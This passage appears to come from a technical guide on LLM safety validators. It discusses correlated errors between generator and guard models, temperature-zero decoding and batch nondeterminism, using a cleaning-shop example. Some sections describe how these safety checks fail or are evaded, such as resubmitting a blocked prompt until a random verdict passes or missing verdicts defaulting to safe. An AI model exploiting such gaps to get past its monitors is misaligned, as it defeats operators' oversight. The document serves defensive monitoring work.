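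A validator can also learn another model's errors if that model labelled its training data. The released training code for the Decider uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples, and GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three judges in the comparison, belongs to the same series. Rao and Callison-Burch mention shared training signals as a possible cause of correlated errors, but they don't know how many examples Sol labelled. Shared training signals from Sol cannot be the whole explanation, because even if Luna repeated every one of the Decider's confident errors, the Google and DeepSeek models must together have repeated about 80% of them to reach the reported total. Still, a developer who used the generator to label a guard model's training examples would be training the guard model to pass whatever the generator wrongly considers safe.

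Validators that share an unclear policy may all misread it in the same way. Human raters put 36% of the learners' essays in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models put no more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters were following conventions that the written criteria left out. They call this explanation exploratory. It does not fit the Decider, which read the same criteria and, in one of its modes, agreed with the human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

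The shop's rule might be "Do not recommend mixing bleach with other products." It leaves unclear whether an answer may recommend bleach today and descaler tomorrow, or bleach straight after a quick rinse. Two models from different companies could both allow the second. A clear rule wouldn't remove every shared error, however. Knight and Leveson, who had revised their specification after an earlier experiment, did not blame it for the faults their students had in common.

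### Ways to make the errors differ

The simplest remedy is to choose a validator from another family. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 14 percentage points less often if they share neither company nor base architecture than if they share both. That is worth having if the alternative costs the same. But unrelated models of average accuracy still gave the same wrong answer in about 40% of these cases, three times the rate for guessing, so a new family alone leaves most of the problem in place. The shop also shouldn't pick a weaker model only because its errors match the generator's less often, since random answers would rarely match them either and would be useless as a check.

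Giving the validator different information addresses the cause more directly. Engineers do something similar in nuclear reactor safety systems, where two channels can measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure, so that one failing sensor doesn't affect both. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this protects against sensor faults but does not guarantee that the programs processing the readings will fail independently.

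The shop's generator might work from the sales descriptions on the website. If the validator used them too, an omission there could mislead both models, however differently they were trained. The validator could instead receive the manufacturer's safety sheet for each product the answer names, which would list the citric acid in "pure lemon power". It could still misread the sheet or fail to recognise which product the answer means.

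A model can also check itself by working through a second representation of the problem. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on formal specifications, which are logical formulas that define which outputs of a program are correct. Language models often write the same wrong formula repeatedly. In one example, a Qwen model produced the same wrong specification in 8 of 30 attempts and the right one in 5, so taking the most frequent answer would have selected the wrong one.

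In their method, the model first writes ten specifications for a task. Software cuts these into fragments and builds two small formal languages from them. Both languages can express all the original specifications, but each specification has a different structure in each language, so the model can't write it the same way twice. The model then writes ten new specifications in each language, and the system accepts a specification only if a solver, a program that proves logical statements, shows that it is equivalent to one written in the other language.

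The method modestly reduced correlated errors. Dai and colleagues measured how often pairs of wrong specifications were wrong in the same way. On the HumanEval+ programming tasks, the rate fell from 25.2% for pairs in a single language to 21.9% for pairs in two languages. On the harder LiveCodeBench tasks, it fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Using two languages was not enough on its own, since the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15% in relative terms when the researchers dropped the requirement that the structures differ.

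As a trade-off, the system accepted a specification for only 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks, while choosing the most frequent answer gave one for 73%. On LiveCodeBench the figures were 9% and 49%. Much of the difference came from rejecting incorrect specifications, because the model's initial attempts included a correct one for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The system also used about 1.4 times as many tokens as choosing the most frequent answer.

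The shop could try a rough equivalent. In one conversation, a model judges the answer against the policy. In another, it only lists the products that the answer tells the customer to use together, and an ordinary program looks up their ingredients in a table of dangerous combinations. The shop passes the answer if both routes find it safe, and sends disagreements to a stronger check. This may or may not reduce the number of unsafe answers that both routes miss, since a solver can prove that two formulas agree but nothing comparable exists for safety verdicts. Disagreements would still be useful for finding unclear instructions. Dai and colleagues describe one that revealed an ambiguity in the task, and the shop's might show where its rule about bleach is unclear.

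Testing whether any of these remedies work requires human labels. Knight and Leveson criticised two earlier experiments in which researchers treated an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it, because this cannot detect an error that both programs make. A company that uses one language model to label the test set for another runs the same risk. If the labelling model misses the same error as the validator, it will record the validator's miss as a correct pass. For this reason, Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pair of model and judge against known correct answers.

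Finding misses with human labels is expensive because misses are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the validator misses 30% of those, someone who reads 1,000 passed answers will most likely find none. Reading only the answers on which two validators disagree finds misses faster, but it can't find those that both validators share. A more efficient method is for people to write requests about the shop's known dangers and label every answer the generator gives, then run the harmful answers through the validator. The share that pass estimates the conditional miss rate for those dangers, and those answers can be added to the validator's training data with their human labels.

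## The case for running a classifier at temperature zero

The main argument for running a classifier at temperature zero is repeatability rather than accuracy. At this setting, a language model that writes out its verdict uses greedy decoding, so the same text should get the same verdict every time.

### What temperature does to a verdict

If *z* is a token's logit, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*):

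*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 stretches the differences between logits, which favours the leading token. A temperature above 1 shrinks them.

Suppose the cleaning shop's validator reads an answer that recommends descaler today and bleach tomorrow. At *T* = 1 it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.40, a ratio of 1.5. At temperature *T* the ratio becomes 1.5 to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 0.2 that is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the probability of "unsafe" is 7.6/8.6 = 0.88. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of "unsafe" approaches 1. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit.

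If *p* is the probability that a run returns "unsafe", two runs on the same text disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The table also gives the flip rate, which here is the share of runs that differ from the more common verdict, and the chance that five runs do not all agree.

| Temperature | Probability of "unsafe" | Flip rate over many runs | Two runs disagree | Five runs do not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
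| 1 | 0.60 | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 31% | 43% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 12% | 21% | 46% |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three measures give very different figures for the same validator, so a flip rate from one study is not comparable with a five-run figure from another.

Temperature matters mostly for borderline texts. If the validator gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.99 at *T* = 1, two runs disagree only 2% of the time, so lowering the temperature can't help much.

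The calculation applies when the verdict is a single token. If the validator writes out its reasoning first, temperature affects every token, and choosing the most probable one at each step may not produce the most probable verdict. Suppose the reasoning can begin in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first always ends in "safe" and the other two in "unsafe". Sampling at *T* = 1 gives "unsafe" 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always takes the first opening and gives "safe".

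### Why a safety verdict should be repeatable

One reason is fairness. If two customers type the same question and the validator blocks only one, any reason the shop gives the blocked customer applies equally to the other.

Repeatable verdicts are also easier to audit and appeal. Suppose a customer complains about a block, and an employee runs the same text through the validator again. With the probabilities above, a run at *T* = 1 would overturn the block 40% of the time by chance. The employee couldn't tell whether the first verdict was a fluke or someone had since changed the policy or the model. With repeatable verdicts, the employee would either get the same decision to examine or know that something had changed.

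The shop also needs to test changes to its prompt. Suppose it keeps 1,000 old cases, 100 of them as borderline as this one and the rest clear. If it ran them twice at *T* = 1 with the same prompt, about 48 verdicts would differ between the runs. So if the shop edits its rule about bleach and 60 verdicts change, it can't tell which changes the edit caused. If verdicts were repeatable, it could attribute all 60 to the edit.

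Small changes to a prompt's wording can change a model's verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to ten questions, using two prompts that asked for the same judgement in different words. Each model judged each pair 20 times with each prompt. The most common verdict changed with the wording in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because 20 runs can't reliably show which verdict is more common when the question is very close.

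A random verdict also lets users get a blocked prompt through by resubmitting it. If the validator blocks a prompt with probability 0.60, someone who submits it five times has a 92% chance of getting it through at least once. At temperature zero, the fifth attempt gets the same verdict as the first. This removes only the easiest attack, since the user can still reword the prompt. Temperature zero gives less protection when the validator checks answers, because the generator may write a different answer each time and one of those may pass. Once an attacker finds a prompt that passes at temperature zero, it will keep passing until the operator changes the check.

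Developers who run their own model could instead sample with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random draws. In principle this also makes verdicts repeatable, but an auditor would have trouble justifying the verdict on a borderline text, because it depends on an arbitrary number.

Variety is often useful in generation. With greedy decoding (temperature zero), a shop that wants five draft descriptions of a new descaler gets the same draft five times. Classification should give one verdict for each input, and a second, different verdict doesn't help the customer. The shop can set a different temperature for each job, even if the same model does both, by writing answers at 0.8 and classifying them in a separate request at zero.

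Researchers who test models as judges often choose zero for the same reason. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models, mostly on recognising undesirable output such as instructions for illegal activity. They used a temperature of zero for everything except testing whether the models kept to a required output format, where they used 0.5 because they wanted some variation. They did not compare verdicts at different temperatures, so their choice is evidence that the practice is common, but not that it helps.

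### What the measurements show

In the main experiment in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged answers to 29 questions, on subjects from coding to ethics. Each question came with two good answers, and the judge had to pick the better one or declare a tie. Yagubyan ran every comparison 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature zero, shuffling the order of the answers between trials. The flip rate for a question is

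flip rate = 1 − (number of trials with the most common verdict) / (number of trials),

so 50 trials that split 43 to 7 give a flip rate of 14%. The averages over all 29 questions were:

| Judge | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Yagubyan takes the temperature 1 figures to mean that about one verdict in seven would change on a second run. This estimate is probably too low, because the flip rate measures how often a run differs from the most common verdict, and two single runs differ from each other more often. On a question with a flip rate of 14%, for example, two runs disagree 24% of the time.

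The flip rate also varied widely between questions. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 others, and one question reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because ties are a third outcome. The formula predicts this pattern if some comparisons are clear and others are close. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so a validator that handles mostly clear cases should change its verdicts less often.

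At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still gave varying verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one of them its flip rate was 50%. Yagubyan attributes this to small numerical differences in how the service runs the model. Shuffling the order of the answers may also have contributed, because even a perfectly repeatable judge would change its choice if it always preferred whichever answer came first. A validator that judges one answer at a time doesn't have this problem, so these results may overstate how much its verdicts would vary at temperature zero.

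Earlier studies found a similar difference. According to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), judges repeat their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

Some judges give a score instead of choosing between answers. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) used one to rate how sycophantic a reply was, meaning how far it flattered or agreed with the user at the expense of accuracy. The judge scored 30 replies, ten each from prompts designed to produce rejection, a neutral tone and extreme flattery. It scored every reply five times at each of three temperatures, and the researchers measured the spread of each reply's five scores at each temperature by their standard deviation.

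| Temperature | Average spread of scores for one reply | Median spread | Rank correlation with the intended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.884 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.881 |

The rank correlation hardly changed, although the average spread grew about fifteenfold. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge's scores put the replies in exactly the intended order.

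This result is weaker evidence about single verdicts than it seems. Bohacek and colleagues averaged each reply's five scores before ranking the replies, which cancels much of the random variation. The three groups were also far apart, so a judge could confuse two similar replies without much effect on the ranking. A validator usually scores a text only once, and if that score is close to the blocking threshold, a spread of one point may change the verdict.

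In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy as well as consistency, but on a task quite different from judging text. They asked language models how far one member of a network should trust another, given the trust levels between other members. Several chains of acquaintances connect the two people, and a chain's strength is the lowest trust level among its links. The model had to give the range from the weakest chain to the strongest. For example, if one chain has links of 4 and 2 and the other has links of 3 and 5, the answer is 2 to 3.

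The researchers ran the task five times at each temperature and counted the questions on which a model's five answers were not all identical. Lower temperatures gave more consistent answers, but accuracy had no clear relationship with temperature. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the more accurate models, were also more consistent than the others, and their accuracy changed least with temperature. A model that assigns nearly all its probability to the right answer would behave this way, because it would rarely sample a different one.

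None of these three comparisons measured safety verdicts. The formula applies to any choice between tokens, so lower temperatures should make safety verdicts more repeatable too. How much more depends on how many borderline texts the validator checks.

### Repeating a wrong verdict

A simple calculation shows why greedy decoding might not improve accuracy. Take all the texts to which a validator gives a 0.60 probability of being unsafe, and let *q* be the share that really are harmful. Greedy decoding blocks all of them, so it is right with probability *q*. Sampling at *T* = 1 blocks each one with probability 0.60, so it is right with probability

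0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*).

Suppose a validator gives "harmful" a probability of 60% for each of a set of borderline texts. If 60% of the texts are in fact harmful, greedy decoding is right 60% of the time and sampling 52%. If only 40% are harmful, those figures fall to 40% and 48%. Greedy decoding is therefore more accurate only if the more probable verdict is right more than half the time. A good validator should usually meet this condition, but there may be too few borderline texts for the difference to affect its overall accuracy much.

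Greedy decoding can produce worse results for an individual text. The bleach advice scored 0.31, so a validator that sampled its verdicts would block it for some customers. With greedy decoding, the validator passes it every time, which treats all customers alike but puts them all at risk. The shop can correct this by blocking at a lower score or using a better validator, but not by changing the temperature.

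Some inconsistency has little to do with random sampling. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare every pair of answers twice, once in each order. A consistent judge would choose the same answer both times, or call a tie both times. They counted how often two Qwen3 models were inconsistent at five temperatures, three of which appear below. In the easier test, the six answers came from six models of varying ability, and in the harder test they all came from one model.

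| Judge | Test | *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Easier | 12.3% | 12.6% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Harder | 37.9% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | Easier | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | Harder | 40.5% | 40.9% | 41.5% |

The rates barely changed with temperature. Feng and colleagues did not test zero, but 0.1 is close to it. A token with a probability of 0.60 at *T* = 1 has a probability of 0.98 at *T* = 0.1.

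In another test, the researchers repeated 800 comparisons 20 times each without changing the order of the answers, and concluded that a new verdict would match the usual one at least 97% of the time. If the judges here were as stable, random variation would be too small to explain most of these failures. Most of the inconsistency would then have to come from the order of the answers, which lowering the temperature doesn't change.

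The order of two answers can affect a validator that compares them, and other arbitrary features of the input can similarly affect a validator that judges a single answer. In the self-checks that Phute and colleagues ran, for example, Llama 2 blocked far more harmless responses when the question came before the text than when it came after. Temperature zero would make each version more repeatable, but it wouldn't show which one to trust.

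*Reliability without Validity* gives the clearest evidence that a judge can be stable and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models from nine providers, all at temperature zero, and measured both repeatability and position bias for 16 of them. To measure repeatability, they ran each comparison three to five times with stored responses switched off, so that every verdict was a new one. To measure position bias, they presented every pair in both orders and calculated

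position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|,

which is zero for a judge that favours neither position.

Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability score of the 16 judges, 0.992 out of 1, but it also had a position bias of 0.192, meaning that one position won about 69% of the time even though every answer appeared equally often in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash also combined high repeatability (0.988) with a large bias (0.125). No other judge had a repeatability score above 0.95 and a bias above 0.10, so the combination is not typical.

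Repeatability was also a poor guide to which judge was right more often. Norman and colleagues tested the judges on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 in the main consistency test, slightly below Qwen 3 8B, but it agreed with the correct verdict on 96.4% of JudgeBench items, compared with 64.5% for Qwen. Their scores after correction for chance agreement were 0.84 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had switched off the built-in reasoning of models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the comparison may not hold in normal use.

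Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who finds a repeatability score above 0.95 also check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling a judge reliable. The shop could run a similar check on answers that people have already labelled, by putting each one through the validator with the policy's rules in a different order, or with the instruction moved from the start to the end, and counting how often the verdict changes. It would also need to compare the verdicts with the human labels, because a validator that wrongly passes the same bleach advice in every version of the test would still be consistent.

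## Whether temperature zero makes verdicts repeatable in practice

At temperature zero, a classifier should give the same text the same verdict every time. Sometimes it doesn't, because the logits can differ slightly between runs. If "safe" and "unsafe" have nearly equal logits, a slight difference can change which is higher, and therefore the verdict.

### How other people's requests change a verdict

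The clearest account of the cause is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. It starts by explaining rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real hardware rounds much more finely, but a model does an enormous number of such sums to produce each logit.

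The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, on a processor with many cores. When the batch is large, each core can add up whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and then combine their subtotals. The two procedures can round differently, so the cleaning shop's validator may produce slightly different logits for the same text at noon, when the server is busy, and at midnight. The number of other customers' requests can affect the result, but the data in them does not.

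Some programs add results in whatever order parallel cores finish, which can change the output between runs. Engineers have often blamed this for inconsistent model outputs, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model generating text typically doesn't work this way. Multiplying the same two matrices on a graphics processor 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time, and a server that receives exactly the same batch again returns exactly the same output. An engineer who reruns a validator on an otherwise idle machine will therefore get the same verdict every time, and may wrongly expect the same in production.

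Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close two tokens' logits must be for batching to change which token ranks first. They ran a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same texts twice alone and then in batches of 32. The two solo runs always agreed. Batching changed the leading token at 62 of 32,640 positions, and at all 62 the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart.

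The size of the effect depended on the number format. In bfloat16, a coarse format that many services use, batching changed the leading token at about 1% of positions, and 99.9% of the shifts in the gap between the top two logits were at most 0.375. For a validator that answers with one token, a gap of 0.375 corresponds to a score of about 0.59. If a guard model behaved like this small Qwen model, batching could change its greedy verdict only on texts scoring between about 0.41 and 0.59, with rare exceptions. The advice to use descaler today and bleach tomorrow, which scored 0.60 in the previous section's example, would be just outside that range.

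A short test can miss the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no shifts with texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, the gap changed at about 54% of positions in batches of 8 or 16, and at none in batches of 32. The software happened to use the same order of addition for some combinations of length and batch size.

A validator that reasons before its verdict is more likely to vary between runs, because each token it writes is another chance for a different token to be chosen, and one different token can change everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

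Different wording does not always lead to a different conclusion. In a test by Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changing only the load on a server changed the final answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) examines whether batching changes a model's refusals, which is closer to a safety check. Automatic scoring found changes in 0.51% of safety cases and 0.14% of tests of ability. But a manual review of 63 apparent changes found only 17 real ones. In most of the others, the scoring program had reacted to a superficial difference, such as a refusal in different words, so the true rate is probably lower.

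### Making the result independent of the batch

A model's output is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same numerical result whichever other requests the server processes with it. To achieve this, engineers make the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this for the three operations in a standard language model that involve long sums. The hardest was attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, ordinary software might split the sum into four parts of 250 one time and a different number of parts another time. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts, so it always uses three of 256 and one of 232.

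With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A small Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the batch-invariant version.

Operators who run their own models can switch on this kind of fix in the two best-known open serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster of SGLang's three supported attention methods. When SGLang's developers sent prompts 50 times in varying batches, one prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every prompt produced the same output each time in deterministic mode. The option is off by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, and vLLM's version was still in beta in 2026.

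vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation lists models its developers have tested with the option. The list includes OpenAI's gpt-oss, on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, and several sizes of Qwen3, on which Qwen3Guard is based. It doesn't name either guard model, so an operator would need to test its own guard model.

The slowdown can be much greater than 34% on large models and busy servers. Xin and colleagues ran two models, one with 70 billion parameters, across four processors. The time per token rose to as much as 6.3 times normal in SGLang's deterministic mode and 10.3 times in vLLM's. Their system, Detent, keeps the faster methods of addition that are already batch-invariant and stops the software from switching between methods as the batch changes. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. *CoRun* (2026) describes padding the requests instead, so that the model always receives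 a batch of the same shape.

One request that needs a repeatable result can also slow down the other requests in its batch. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), adding such a request forced the whole batch through the slower software and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why operators use these modes mostly for debugging and verification. LMSYS recommended SGLang's mode mainly for such purposes.

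A separate validator avoids this problem, because the operator can make the validator batch-invariant and leave the generator in its fast mode. If the shop's costs rose in proportion to running time, a 34% slowdown would add about $70 to the $210 it spends on the small guard model per million exchanges. The real figure might be quite different, since the slowdown measurements mostly involved generating long texts and a guard model mostly processes input.

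With vLLM or SGLang in these batch-invariant modes, an operator can also get the same output each time at a temperature above zero by fixing the seed.

### Ten runs on a commercial service

Most operators rent their models and can't change how the supplier adds numbers. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how repeatable verdicts are for these operators. He tested four judges on Google Cloud at temperature zero, each fixed to a single version: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

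The judges assessed answers by ten models to prompts from three public benchmarks. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), they compared each answer with a fixed reference answer and chose the better one or declared a tie. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer from 1 to 10. Ayyagari generated the answers once and ran every judgement ten times with the answers in the same order. Shuffling may explain some of the flips that remained at temperature zero in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but it can't explain the flips Ayyagari found.

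His flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts, averaged over all comparisons. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If the judge picks one answer in seven runs and the other in three, 7 × 3 = 21 pairs differ, so the flip rate for that comparison is 47%. Yagubyan's definition would give 30% for the same ten verdicts. For MT-Bench, Ayyagari counted how often two runs differed on which of two models scored higher or whether they tied. The figures below use only the first question of each two-part prompt, because the judges had to assess the second part without seeing the first.

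| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 14.7% |

The flips were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time. Most of these comparisons had more than one dissenting verdict in ten, and half were split 7 to 3 or more evenly. All four judges had similar disagreement rates on the comparisons where their verdicts varied, so they differed in how many such comparisons they had.

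Gemini's overall ranking of the ten models was much more stable than its individual verdicts. In all ten runs it put the same models in first place, the top three and the top five, and no model went from beating the reference answers overall to losing to them. It swapped two closely matched Llama models on AlpacaEval 2 in four of the runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of runs.

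That stability is more useful to someone ranking models than to the shop. Random flips largely cancel out over hundreds of verdicts, so the shop could get a steady estimate of the share of answers its validator blocks. But each customer's answer gets only one verdict. If the validator flipped as often as Gemini did on Arena-Hard, two runs over the same 1,000 answers would disagree on about 49 of them.

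The figure for a safety validator could be quite different, because the answers in this experiment, like those in Yagubyan's, were often of similar quality. The judges also wrote an explanation before each verdict, so small numerical differences could affect more tokens. Ayyagari did not compare any verdicts with human labels, so the experiment did not measure accuracy.

It also doesn't establish why the verdicts changed. Ayyagari regards batching as one likely cause. Another is that some models send each token to only a few of their components, called experts, and the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch. A supplier may also run requests on different generations of hardware. A customer can't see any of these.

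When comparing the judges, Ayyagari also did not stop the service from returning stored responses, which would make a judge seem steadier than it is. If this happened more often for Haiku than for Sonnet, it would account for some of the fortyfold difference between them. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget available, and more reasoning might have made it steadier or less steady.

### Newer models without a temperature setting

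On some newer models, operators can no longer choose temperature zero. The checklist in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* includes removing temperature and two related sampling settings from every request, and the company advises guiding the model through its prompt instead. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, a request that includes these settings returns an error, according to the *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. A clearer prompt may make verdicts on a borderline text less evenly split, but it doesn't replace sampling with greedy decoding.

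Reasoning is also becoming harder to turn off. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons, though Anthropic's effort setting controls how much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still has a mode that answers without reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 reasons by default but may skip it on simple requests at lower effort. An operator that wants a short, repeatable verdict should test for the lowest effort that is still accurate enough, because two runs have fewer chances to diverge when the model generates fewer tokens.

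Older models on commercial services have kept the temperature setting longer. Ayyagari used temperature zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro and three earlier Claude models, and Yagubyan used it with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. These uses don't show what Google's and OpenAI's newest models accept, so an operator has to check the exact model it plans to use. An operator that runs an open-weight guard model on its own hardware can set the temperature in each request through vLLM or SGLang.

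### Changes to the model, the prompt and the format

Even with perfect arithmetic, verdicts can change if the model changes. Some suppliers offer an alias, a general name that they can later point at a newer version. An operator that uses an alias may therefore get a new validator without changing its own software. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, has both an alias and an identifier that ends in a date, while Claude Haiku 5.5 has only one fixed identifier.

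A new version of a judge can rank models differently. Averaged over all the runs, Ayyagari's two Sonnet judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, put about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard. A fixed identifier prevents that kind of change, but a supplier can still alter its hardware or serving software under the same identifier.

Suppliers also retire old model versions. Ayyagari had planned to test an earlier Gemini Pro model, but Google withdrew it from the platform during the study. Anthropic has retired Claude Haiku 3.5, the model it once fine-tuned for its own classifiers, from its main service. An operator that fixes its validator to one version will therefore eventually have to switch to another and retest the validator.

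Changes to the prompt can have larger effects than batching on the server. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested edits that should make no difference, such as renaming the keys in the prompt. On harm and grading tasks, these edits changed 24.2% of decisions by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 1.1% by the 8-billion version. Putting several texts in one prompt to save money had a larger effect on the 8-billion model, changing 12.8% of its decisions, and changed 17.0% of a 32-billion version's decisions about harm. If the shop checks answers in groups, the verdict on one customer's answer can depend on which other answers are in the group. Batch-invariant software doesn't prevent this, because the other answers are part of the model's input.

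In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, the software couldn't find a verdict in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses. The model was supposed to explain its choice and then give the verdict, but some explanations hit the 4,096-token limit first. Ayyagari attributes the long explanations to a known fault of greedy decoding, in which a model repeats the same passage until something stops it. The very small reasoning budget probably contributed. He solved the problem with structured output, which restricts the model to a fixed format with a field for the verdict. In the main experiment, at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable.

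Newer models can fail to return a verdict in other ways. Ayyagari forced the Claude judges to submit their verdicts through a software tool, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reject requests that force tool use. Anthropic recommends structured output or an optional tool with a strict format instead. On Haiku 5.5, reasoning counts towards the response length limit, so an operator that allows only a few tokens for "safe" or "unsafe" may get reasoning and no verdict.

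Anthropic's safety classifiers can also decline a request to Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. This is a particular risk for a validator because its input is sometimes harmful. With Sonnet 5.5, operators can have Anthropic automatically retry some declined requests on the older Sonnet 5, and the verdict then comes from a different model.

The operator has to decide in advance what happens when no verdict arrives. If the shop's software treats a missing verdict as "safe", a formatting fault can let an unsafe answer through. If it blocks the answer, the customer may get an apology in place of a safe answer. The software could request a verdict again first, but either way it should record these failures separately from real verdicts.

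### What an operator can still do

The simplest way to make verdicts repeatable is to store them. Before calling the validator, the shop's software can check whether the validator has already judged exactly the same input under the same policy and model version, and if so, reuse that verdict. This works with any supplier and at any temperature. Like temperature zero, it protects better against resubmission when the validator checks prompts than when it checks answers. Both methods also preserve mistakes, so an employee needs a way to overrule a stored verdict.

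For audits and appeals, the shop should also keep the full prompt, the model's identifier, the settings and the raw output with each verdict. An employee can then examine a decision without reproducing it and see whether the policy or the identifier has changed since.

If the supplier offers a dated or otherwise fixed identifier, the shop should use it. Before the supplier retires that version, the shop can run a set of labelled cases through both it and its replacement. An operator that needs more control can host an open-weight guard model and switch on batch invariance. It should also keep the software version and processor type the same, because Thinking Machines Lab notes that changing either may change the numbers. SGLang includes a test of whether repeated requests give identical outputs.

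Whichever arrangement it chooses, the operator should measure the flip rate itself. The shop could check 300 recent exchanges ten times each, including some that were hard to judge. At the invented prices used earlier, those 3,000 checks would cost about 63 cents with the small guard model and $6.30 with the large one. The shop should spread the runs over busy and quiet periods and turn off the supplier's stored responses where possible. It also has to turn off its own stored verdicts, or every repeat will return the first verdict.

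Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, but five are too few to judge how stable the verdict on any single text is. If a text gets "safe" all five times, the true chance of "unsafe" on another run could still be as high as about 45%. The average rate of disagreement over 300 texts is much more informative, and it gives the shop a baseline for later tests. If about 5% of verdicts differ between two runs when nothing has changed, then 15% after an edit to the policy means the edit had an effect. Texts whose verdicts keep changing are the ones to send to a person or decide by repeated votes.

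## The case for thresholded scores and repeated votes

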